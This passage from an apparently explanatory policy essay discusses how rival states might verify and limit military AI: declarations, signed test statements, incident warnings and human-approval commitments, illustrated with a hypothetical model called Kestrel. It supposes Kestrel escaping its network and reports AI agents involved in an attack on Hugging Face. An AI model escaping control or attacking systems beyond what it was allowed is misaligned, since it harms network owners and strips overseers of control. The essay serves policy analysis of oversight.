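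Iraq also shows the danger of false alarms. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. Inspectors had found no evidence of this but could not prove that nothing remained hidden. An agency that knew of 10,000 missing AI chips would have the same difficulty, because it could not tell whether the chips were training Kestrel or lying broken in a warehouse.

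### Declarations and signed statements

States could reduce some of the danger without finding every model. The simplest measure would be to declare that a military model exists while keeping its abilities secret. A government might report how many models it has above an agreed size, which ministry is responsible for each, and when each was last tested. The United States and Russia similarly exchanged numbers of deployed nuclear warheads under the New START treaty without revealing their designs.

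A declaration would give the other side someone to call in an emergency. It would also make hiding Kestrel a punishable breach. But a dishonest government could declare two models and keep a third secret. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that AI developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight, and an army's reports about itself deserve no more trust. Even honest numbers might alarm a rival, who would have to guess what the models could do.

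Governments could go further and agree on a shared standard for testing military models, with each government testing its own. A named official would sign a statement that Kestrel had met the standard, which might require that it kept to its permitted targets in a set number of simulated operations and that its weights were under guard. The statement could include a fingerprint of the weights. If Kestrel later caused an accident, investigators with access to it could at least tell whether the army had used the version it tested.

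Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but does not make them publish the result. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its military reviews new weapons under its own rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict such reviews are.

The same would be true of a signed statement about Kestrel. It would be useful mainly at home, because an official who had to sign it might insist on tests that the army would otherwise skip. The US Army, for instance, would probably ask for a standard that allowed the agents it wants from ECHOTRIBBLE.

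### Warnings when a model gets out

If Kestrel escaped from its network, its owner would have a strong reason to warn the other side before it mistook the escape for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other at once about an accident that might lead to an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Neither had to reveal anything about the weapon's design.

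The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September could carry such warnings. The sender might usefully identify the networks in danger and explain how to recognise the intruder, without mentioning Kestrel or its training. It would still have to admit that it had lost control of something, and might prefer to stay silent and hope that nobody noticed.

A side might also not realise that its own model was responsible, just as OpenAI at first failed to recognise its own agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. An agreement to send warnings would therefore work better if each side kept records that let it recognise its own models' activity. Such an agreement would help with accidents but would not prevent a deliberate attack.

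### Limits on what a model may decide

Two governments can also restrict what military AI does without limiting its development. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment concerned one kind of decision, which both leaders had an obvious interest in keeping for themselves because its consequences are so large.

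The understanding of November 2026 was broader and much less clear. On 20 November, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. In the same interview, Bessent said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

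The two descriptions would have different effects. If a person has to take part in any military decision, an AI agent could not choose its next target on an enemy's network by itself. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, a commander could approve the operation once and let the agents choose hundreds of targets. An army might also say that breaking into a few computers was not a major operation.

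VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so there is no text to show which version the leaders meant. The public also has only the American side's account of this promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

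Even a precisely worded text would be hard to verify. CSET's *AI Verification* notes that researchers have proposed few practical ways to check limits on decisions such as the use of force. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that another state can check. The claim that "a human was involved" is difficult to check because a drone attack or cyberattack looks much the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour or pressed "approve" after two seconds. The army could keep signed records of each approval, but it would be very unlikely to show them to a rival during a crisis.

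The understanding could still influence how each army writes its rules and trains its officers, and a written version would give diplomats a text to cite after an accident. The understanding would be more useful if it named specific decisions, such as firing a missile or attacking a power grid, and stated how much a person must know before approving one. Either government could keep to it and still run Kestrel in secret.
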